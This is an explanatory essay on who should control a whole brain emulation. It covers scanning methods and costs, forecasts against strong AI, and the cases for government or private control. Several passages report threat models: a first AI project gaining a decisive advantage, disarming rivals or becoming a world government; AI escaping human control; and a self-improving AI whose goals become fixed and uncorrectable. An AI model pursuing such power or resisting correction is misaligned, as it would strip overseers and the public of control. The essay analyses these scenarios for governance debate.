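# Who should control a brain emulation: government programmes, private teams and the route to strong AI

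## What a brain emulation is and what controlling one would mean

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in very fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond, and run the result on a computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the goal as one-to-one modelling of the brain's function, with a virtual or real body for the model to act through. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even produced a faithful emulation of a worm's. Researchers have long discussed emulation as one route to strong AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all mental tasks.

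Control matters because an emulation's operator could benefit from copying it or running it faster than a living brain. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by a career-advice charity, adds that digital people would probably bring rapid economic growth and could lock in one set of values for a very long time, since they neither age nor die. The worst case it mentions is a stable totalitarian state. A ministry, a university, a start-up and the copied person would each have different reasons to use an emulation and would answer to different people.

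### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest technical survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The report also requires a model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons to count as "whole".

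This definition excludes some projects with similar names. In November 2026 a neuroscience institute at Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, and the data come from many brains, so the model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions were.

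It is harder to say who should control a generic emulation, built from many people's brain data, because it would have no single original with an obvious claim to it. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, expects the first emulations to be of this type, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he treats a copy that preserves one person's memories and character as a further and more speculative step. Much of the argument about control assumes a copy of a particular person and would need rethinking if the first working model were a composite.

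### How to build one

The scan starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, remove it and, in the standard method, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick. The procedure destroys the brain. Scanning a living brain looks physically out of reach, for reasons given in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder. A microscope has to resolve about 15 nanometres to see individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, several thousand times coarser, and the best optical method for living tissue reaches only a millimetre or so below the surface.

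The next step is imaging, for which there are two competing methods. Electron microscopes resolve more than enough detail, but their grey images show shape and almost nothing about which proteins are at a synapse. In expansion microscopy, chemists soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its original size, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, four to six in one pass and up to about twenty over several.

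Software traces each neuron and its contacts through the images to produce a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections. The software sometimes cuts one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have had to find and repair both kinds of error by eye. Schons puts the work at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Expert reviewers working on one cubic millimetre of human cortex took about three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take some 300 billion hours, which no institution could pay for. Automation has changed the outlook. Google Research's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 80, and the non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein "barcodes" that make them easier to tell apart.

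A connectome is only a wiring diagram. Modellers also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change with use. Djbinder calls this step functionalization and considers it the least certain of all. The biophysics of a neuron's response over milliseconds is well understood, but learning depends on synapses that strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and form and vanish over days, through chemistry that nobody can yet watch at synaptic resolution in an intact brain. Current models therefore mostly leave learning out. For example, the fruit-fly model that the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 cannot form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might still talk sensibly. Djbinder compares it to a person on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same but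 has altered moods, habits of learning and personality.

Recordings from living brains would help to set these rules, but they are limited. The best whole-animal recordings of single neurons in the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes. For brains the size of a mouse's or larger, researchers will have to infer activity from structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

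The last step is to run the model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion neurons, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed. The team had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron a fraction of its natural number of synapses. The run was therefore a useful test of computing capacity, but it did not emulate anyone's brain.

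### What it would cost

Most of the detailed calculations for a human brain come from djbinder's memo, which builds on the 2025 survey. djbinder takes responsibility for the ideas and discloses that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations. The results are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

Take electron microscopy first. Twenty machines would need roughly four years for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, which gives some 190,000 microscope-years and a bill of around $100 billion at current prices. (Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate of five years for the same twenty machines; that would raise the total to 240,000.)

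In the best demonstration of expansion microscopy so far, one microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, it would cover 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A newer type of light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but not yet at the necessary resolution. If someone combines that speed with the finer method, a scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $4 billion, at up to $250,000 per instrument.

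The staffing estimate follows from the same plan. Technicians would divide the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work on each, or 1.8–3 million hours in total. Finishing in a year would take 900 to 1,500 full-time workers, or 1,000 to 2,000 with supervision and quality control. Including the people who build the microscopes, staffing would peak at 1,500 to 4,000. This appendix mistakenly lists 6.5 hours as the time to image a whole block, but the main text gives that time for a thousandth of a block. Even with the faster microscopes, a block would take about five days. Correcting the error roughly doubles the schedule for each block but doesn't change the labour estimate, because the microscopes run unattended. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world now work directly on brain emulation.

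Learning the rules by which neurons change is a separate expense of unknown size. Djbinder estimates that a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't claim to know how many are needed.

The cost of running an emulation comes mostly from simulating its synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them, and a fairly detailed model that updates each one 10,000 times a second needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing, manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this sort of work, so the model would need around 200,000 chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly every update would compute no change. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives does 10 to 50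 times less work overall. Memory then becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses fills between 1 and 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one running copy needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The low end of these ranges assumes that the modellers can delete most of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown.

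In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 forecasters on the prediction site give a lower figure, with a central estimate of about $5,300 for one hour of the emulation's own experience and a range from $90 to $236,000. Djbinder thinks an emulation might run at up to five times human speed. At that speed, the higher figure drops to between $4,000 and $16,000 per experienced hour, a range that includes the Metaculus central estimate.

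Schons estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in total and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons. Schons calls the numbers optimistic and says that costs could be ten times as high and that a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The same essay extrapolates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at present equipment prices, so the estimate of tens of billions for a full human emulation depends on equipment becoming much cheaper by the 2040s.

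### Which comes first

Older forecasts put emulation in the second half of this century. Sandberg's 2014 model, as summarised in Overcoming Bias' *Computing cost floor soon*, gave even odds of emulation by 2059 if it ever comes, and a 10% chance before 2040. Opinion has since become slightly more optimistic. Muir's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), written for the Allen Institute, a brain-research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

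Forecasts for strong AI have moved much further. In the memo, Djbinder expected it within 20 years and probably within five to ten, already sooner than emulation. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would more than meet the definition of strong AI above.

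Their largest piece of evidence was a report by the evaluator METR on the AI company Anthropic, from which they infer that AI now speeds up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They published in haste and warn of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other forecasts that were shortened in the same weeks, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but also found many sceptics. The sceptics would have to be right by a wide margin for emulation to arrive before strong AI. There is no mouse connectome yet, and funding specifically for emulation probably runs to the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI.

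Strong AI probably could not deliver an emulation at once, because much of the work is physical. Djbinder estimates that establishing how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, since cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. A trial on a mouse brain would take another two to four months, and the human scan two to four more. Each stage mostly has to wait for the one before. The very optimistic total is six months, which assumes that everything works first time and about $10 billion of equipment runs in parallel; a year or more is more likely. If AI that outperforms top experts arrived at the end of 2027, Djbinder's estimate implies that a human emulation could follow around 2029, some two decades before Schons's date. Schons doubts that AI could shorten the work that much, because gains in some steps will not multiply through a chain of dozens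 of dependent steps limited by chemistry and hands-on skill. Djbinder and Schons disagree about how long emulation would lag behind strong AI, but neither gives much reason to think emulation will come first.

The argument that it might was once stronger. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, observed that emulation could bring an abrupt jump in ability, because its makers would be "stealing" a finished technology from nature instead of designing one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that partial knowledge of the brain would probably feed into ordinary AI well before anyone completed an emulation. AI has since advanced without much help from emulation or partial knowledge of the brain. Djbinder finds almost no contribution from neuroscience to AI progress in the past five years.

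If strong AI comes first, its owner will be best placed to build the first emulation, so the struggle over who controls emulations will largely have happened already, over AI. Emulation could come first, or matter as an alternative, if governments agreed to halt work on advanced AI and the halt held for years. Djbinder multiplies two guesses of 10% each to get a chance of about 1% that such a halt is feasible and emulations are also useful for safety. Neither guess rests on data, so another forecaster could defend a figure several times higher.

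### The powers that control covers

"Control" is a loose word for at least seven powers, which different parties could hold.

Somebody has to choose whom to scan, and that choice determines whose character and loyalties the copies start with. It is hard to undo because the scan destroys the brain. If the technicians miss an important protein, they cannot scan the brain again to record it.

The raw images of a human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, which only a very large organisation could store. The wiring information that an emulation needs is about a million times smaller. At 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, it is about two petabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard drives. Whoever held those drives could quickly lose them to a thief with a van or to a government seizure.

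Anyone who has the file also needs the 10,000 to 40,000 chips to run it, and the chips' owner can refuse to run it or switch off the machines, even if a contract forbids it. By djbinder's estimates, 1% of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 emulations. A university with the file but no data centre would have to rent chips from a company or ask a state for access.

The first emulation of a person requires paying for the research and the scan, but each further copy costs only its computing time. One volunteer could therefore become a workforce, and whoever may authorise copies decides how large it gets. An operator can also pause an emulation by stopping the program and saving its state, then resume it later or never. This is a valuable safeguard if something goes wrong, but it is also a drastic power over the emulated person if that person has interests of their own.

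Editing covers any change to the model after the scan. Even common drugs can have large effects through small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. An editor with access to every synapse could change far more, for instance by making the emulation more obedient, though djbinder expects the effects of such changes to be very hard to interpret. Editing also includes training a smaller, cheaper network to imitate the emulation, but that network might lack whatever made the original trustworthy.

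The last power is to decide who may use the copies, and for what. Someone can hold it without holding any of the others. A company might own the chips and the file while a ministry decides which agencies get access, or a court might bar certain uses without owning anything. The powers have already begun to separate in fruit-fly research, where one group published the connectome and another built a working model from it.

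### The institutions that might hold them

In a government-led project, a state directs the goals, the staff and the use of the results, whoever does the technical work. No state is known to run such a project for human brain emulation. The closest example in brain mapping may be MICrONS, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Its consortium recorded and mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Some proposals would go further and merge all of a country's or an alliance's work on strong AI into one project.

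Publicly funded research also uses taxpayers' money, but the universities and institutes that carry it out choose their own methods and usually publish their results. The US National Institutes of Health fund BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The European Union's Human Brain Project was an earlier and larger example. Funding such work does not in itself give a state the power to copy, pause or edit an emulation.

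On the private side, a large company such as Google has its own data centres and has already built some of the best tracing software. A small team with private money, of a few to a few dozen people, would have to buy or borrow the chips and microscopes needed for a human brain. Eon Systems is a start-up of this kind. Consortia combine different types of organisation. Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google Research have together recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Stanford's digital twin is also a mixture, a university project funded by a venture capitalist and other donors. The university declined to disclose the amount.

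Zanichelli and colleagues think the next stage suits start-ups and "focused research organisations", non-profits that exist to build one tool or dataset, better than academic laboratories alone. But they expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion and to need one large central facility, so fewer groups might be able to contribute. If a human programme cost tens of billions, as Schons estimates, even fewer could.

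## The case for a government-led project

Almost everyone who has argued for state control had strong AI in mind, not emulations. Their starting premise is that whoever builds strong AI first may gain a kind of power that democracies normally reserve for elected governments.

### If the first project ends up in charge

Forethought, a research non-profit, gives the most careful version of the argument in *AGI and World Government*, published in January 2026 as work in progress. The paper covers only one scenario, in which the first project to build strong AI gradually becomes a de facto world government. Progress might instead stall, competitors might catch up, AI might escape human control, or countries might coordinate sensibly. Forethought argues only that the world-government scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that such a project is desirable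 overall.

If engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers choose, which researchers call alignment, someone has to write those aims down and decide what happens when the document is unclear or needs changing. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the board would then control how the project's systems behave, along with any systems those systems go on to build.

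If strong AI can do AI research, each generation might produce a better one faster than the last, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The project could then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most able people, well before anyone else. That might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other power large enough to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that such a project could quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or sabotage rival projects. It could also hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls all this speculative. The likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project relies on outside suppliers.

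If the board of the first project might end up governing the world, it matters a great deal whether that board belongs to a company or a government. Nobody has designed or tested company governance for controlling political power. AI that obeyed a chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. AI that obeyed the company's formal rules would be safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if everyone followed the rules, the largest shareholders would have ultimate power. Democratic government has a better record of controlling political power than any other system, and far more legitimacy. This comparison supports a government-led project only in a democracy.

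Finally, Forethought expects a state to step in even if a company leads the project. The company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the company's power becomes obvious. A private project would therefore turn into a government one, but in haste and without allies. For the same reason, Forethought considers a company less likely to become a world government than either a single state or a consortium of states. Only other countries could restrain a state's project, by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making.

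These last claims are in tension. If states can restrain companies but little can restrain a state, then anyone who mainly fears a world government of any kind has a reason to prefer a private builder. Forethought's preference still holds if the state would take over anyway, or if rule by a company would be so much worse that its lower probability doesn't compensate. The argument therefore depends heavily on the forecast of a hasty takeover, which Forethought supports mainly by arguing that governments would have the means to carry one out.

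### Spies and the chain of command

The security argument for a government-led project does not depend on a world government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing the weights its top priority and thinks a private company probably couldn't stop it. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, but concedes that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

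Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence would be safer under a government chain of command than under a company's. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon at first, and a chief executive who controlled it could plausibly overthrow the US government. The US armed forces could already seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long prevented this, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

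A merged project could also slow down more easily. If tests on a new system gave ambiguous results, its leaders could delay the next training run by three months and use part of their lead to work on safety. Separate companies would all have to agree to the delay, and at least one might refuse.

Aschenbrenner's model is closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalisation, and might be a joint venture in which the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. This would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies are allowed to make components for nuclear weapons but not to possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, with the project under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By early December 2026 the US government had announced no such merger.

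The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed part of the idea in the same year. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress would let the executive sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others in the queue. With these two measures the government could buy a great deal very quickly, but neither deals with safety or gives the government command of the finished system. A programme that stopped there would address Aschenbrenner's fear of China but not the fear of powerful chief executives.

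It is also unclear whether there is a race. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. That may change, and a country can come close to strong AI without naming it as a goal, but Chan's testimony weakens the case for a crash programme to win a race.

Rivals can also gain capabilities without stealing a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Guards and vetting do little to stop a rival from learning from a product's answers. A government project could prevent this by keeping its best systems off the market, but that would also withhold them from everyone else.

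The security argument therefore supports state help more strongly than state control, and even that help might not require merging projects. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought notes that a single project would have more resources for security but might provoke larger and earlier attacks, and that the US government could instead help several projects protect themselves.

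### The case from the left

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the state should take AI away from its owners because a handful of "oligarchs" should not hold a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives. Much of the evidence comes from the industry. According to Ackerman, Anthropic backed a draft bill under which regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. One of the company's senior researchers puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

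Some readers took the column for a proposal to bail the companies out. Ackerman replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman rejects the model of France, which paid industry heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman sees the issue as one of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few owners have the final say, and would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

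Ackerman leaves open whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Confiscating them without payment makes this uncertainty less of a problem, because the public would lose little by seizing a worthless company. Using the Act is harder to reconcile with Ackerman's objection to AI "embedding itself within the Security State", because it would put the companies at the disposal of the president who commands that state. Public ownership in Ackerman's sense would need some further arrangement to put the public in charge.

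Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a milder proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would have the government step in if investors abandon the two companies, and they point to the country's history of fostering space and telecommunications technology for the public good. Publicly owned models could follow democratic values, whereas market incentives have pulled both companies away from their founding promises. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

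### What a careful project would need

None of these arguments shows that a government would run the project well. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a centralised US project to build strong AI less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the US should pursue one. The report draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. It refers to four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. The report proposes seven features to put these priorities into practice.

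| Feature | What the project would do | Precedent or model |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities to leaders at set intervals, after each set increase in computing and whenever one appears; protect dissenters | CRITIC, the US channel for urgent intelligence |
| Pause protocols | Let any technician halt a training run, with more senior approval for longer halts | The cord that stops a Toyota assembly line |
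| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to forbid a training run or a new use | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check safety practice and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' real progress and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and a coup from inside | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
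| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty limiting AI | The 1988 US–Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up or take over the project's own research | OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment plan, for the safety research |

The board would have more power than its wartime predecessor. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding. Engineers would have to present a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board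 approved.

Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project that kept to these rules would probably have to pause. A single project could apply one set of thresholds without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it, though a foreign one still might. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious, which is why the geopolitics division would be separate from the people building the system. Stopping would be harder to justify in the Commission's version, because Congress would have dedicated that programme to "racing".

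### Money, law and competence

A government could fund the project itself if it were alarmed enough, or direct one that private investors largely paid for. The usual objection is that no government could do this, because private investors are spending on a scale that governments rarely match outside war. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI-related investment in 2026 at close to $600 billion in the United States and over $1 trillion worldwide. The Commerce Department equity investments it lists, in Intel and in smaller chip and quantum-computing companies, total about $12 billion, or 2% of the American figure. But Aschenbrenner recalls that in 2020 Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income within weeks of taking the pandemic seriously.

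Legal power is less certain. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control how essential supplies are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a president might use the second power to claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a leading model, which would come close to nationalisation without any change of ownership. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

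A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require certain AI companies to transfer half their equity to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service warns that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the Act as unconstitutional. Ackerman's plan would be even more vulnerable to such a challenge, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation.

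Lesser forms of control are easier to obtain. The US government required a "golden share" as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A golden share gives its holder governance rights, such as a veto over major decisions. The Chinese state's investments in AI companies often give it decision rights too. Such a veto could stop a chief executive from selling or moving a project, but it wouldn't put officials in charge of the research.

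The weakest point in the case is the government's competence, as Aschenbrenner largely concedes. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research. An American committee then ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy again, and isn't confident that it would handle the safety decisions well. He argues only that start-ups would do worse. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, adds that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a good reason to ask for strong evidence this time, but it doesn't settle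 the matter, because governments did keep control of nuclear weapons and few people regret it.

### Which arguments carry over to emulations

If strong AI comes first, all of these arguments apply to emulations indirectly, through whoever controls the AI. An emulation built without superintelligence is the more interesting case.

In that case the argument from decisive strategic advantage mostly fails. By the estimates in djbinder's memo, all the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. That is enough to staff a medium-sized company, but not to automate an economy or disarm an army. The argument would hold if running costs fell by a factor of thousands. Ackerman's worry about jobs also depends on cheap labour, and an emulation that costs thousands of dollars per hour of experience threatens almost no one's job.

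The forecast of a hasty takeover is also weaker, because scanning a human brain would be too large and slow a project to surprise officials, and they would have years to decide what to do. The slow pace also suits Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, because a board could require a new safety case before the first human scan, the first run and any copying.

Forethought's opening point about obedience applies only partly to emulations. A company's board could not simply write an emulation's aims, because they would come from the person scanned. The board would instead choose the person and authorise edits, and company governance is no better tested for that than for ruling a country.

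The security argument for a government-led AI project is the one that carries over best to emulation. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that secrecy helps only if a technology has some hard step that a rival cannot reproduce, and doubts that the software built around AI models is such a step. In emulation, scanning the brain and studying how neurons change are hard steps of this kind, and a thief who copied the finished file could skip both. Running the file would still take a large data centre, so the most likely thieves are foreign states and very large companies. A small private team would have little chance of keeping a foreign intelligence service out.

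Money is much less of an obstacle here. The US government put $8.9 billion into Intel, which is close to the memo's figure of $10 billion for the equipment for a fast human emulation. Even Schons's estimate of tens of billions for the whole effort is less than American investors now spend on AI in two months. A rich state could pay for an emulation programme without taking over any company.

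## The case for private teams and companies

People who favour private control of strong AI or emulation disagree about who should have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, wanted a few unusually careful people to do the work. The economist Robin Hanson prefers many firms that compete, trade and copy one another. Ben Goertzel, who works on the open-source AI project OpenCog, objects to any authority restricting the research to a chosen few. A defender of today's AI companies cannot simply combine these arguments, because an outright win by a careful team would end the competition Hanson wants, and Goertzel wants to move AI away from large companies as well as governments.

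### A few careful people

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from a dispute the two held on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected an AI to eventually become able to improve its own design and then pull far ahead of everyone, perhaps within weeks. The goals it had by the end of that process would stay fixed permanently. If its builders understood it only shallowly, those goals would probably be wrong, and nobody could correct them.

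Avoiding this would take mathematics that nobody had developed. An AI would need a way to rewrite itself a billion times without disturbing its goals, and its builders would need a precise account of which goals to give it. Tests would not be enough, because the behaviour of a weak AI is poor evidence of what the same AI will do once it is strong. Yudkowsky thought good intentions were common and mattered less than understanding that one mistake could be fatal and being able to tell a strong guarantee from a weak one. If few researchers can do both, a safe team will be small. A small team could still succeed if Yudkowsky was right that intelligence depends more on a few deep insights into design than on a large store of knowledge.

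It is less clear how far anyone planned to act on this. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) recalls that the Institute's early plan seemed to be to gather brilliant people to build a safe AI in secret. This is a critic's impression, and Goertzel adds that the Institute has matured a great deal since. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he did not know how to build such an AI.

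Nobody outside a secret team could check its work or its motives. Yudkowsky answered that the builders should have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and act on that, rather than write their own politics into it. Hanson replied that this would still be the builders' own choice, however high-minded, and that many people would see the attempt as an "act of war" against them. Yudkowsky compared this to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But people could judge Washington by what he did with power, whereas they would have to trust a secret team beforehand. The most biased project leaders would presumably count themselves among the careful ones, and Hanson pointed out that the danger comes mainly from them.

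Very little in this argument depends on private money. In one passage that Goertzel quotes, Bostrom imagines the United Nations sponsoring a project with a single scientist, which would be as small and careful as the projects Yudkowsky favours. The argument also doesn't help the companies that lead AI now. Goertzel already saw Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM driving progress in 2015. Companies of that size have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, so they can't claim the virtues of a small group that puts safety before speed.

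With emulation, a careful team would avoid the hardest part of Yudkowsky's problem, because it would choose a person to scan instead of writing an AI's goals. Yudkowsky considered emulations modified humans and expected human troubles from them, including resentment of exploitation and "lots of smart people that seemed nice at first all slowly going insane".

### Many competing firms

Hanson doubted that any small group could pull so far ahead, and cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would improve rapidly because a team would use each version to develop the next. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had foreseen the future of the computer, the century's most powerful invention, more clearly than almost anyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and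 dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as a few key insights. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop of self-improvement had been too weak, and expected a much stronger one in an AI that could redesign itself.

Hanson then described how firms might develop emulations. Dozens of groups would try when an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. The first sane, cooperative emulation would attract enormous investment. Because there are probably few ways to build one, the leader would be little more than a year ahead of its rivals. The leader might make trillions of dollars, but leaks, common standards and dependence on suppliers would keep it from taking over the world.

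Hanson also proposed ways to keep such firms in check. They could buy shares in one another, so that each would gain from a rival's success and have less reason to race. Developers would have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for the harm their creations might plausibly do. Insurers would then have a reason to test the systems and slow the work down. This scheme is sensible for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for the end of civilisation. Hanson conceded that a project with extremely destructive creations might receive a larger share of the gains than of the losses, which gave "some grounds for wider regulation".

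Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that governments would let firms compete. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood what a firm was about to release would nationalise the firm. Hanson replied that a total war over technology exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it, so talk of one helps to bring it about. He also saw a "vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" that officials had justified by the need to win some technological race. His first point is a good objection to the U.S.-China commission's call for a programme dedicated to "racing", which would signal to China that a race was on even if there had been none before.

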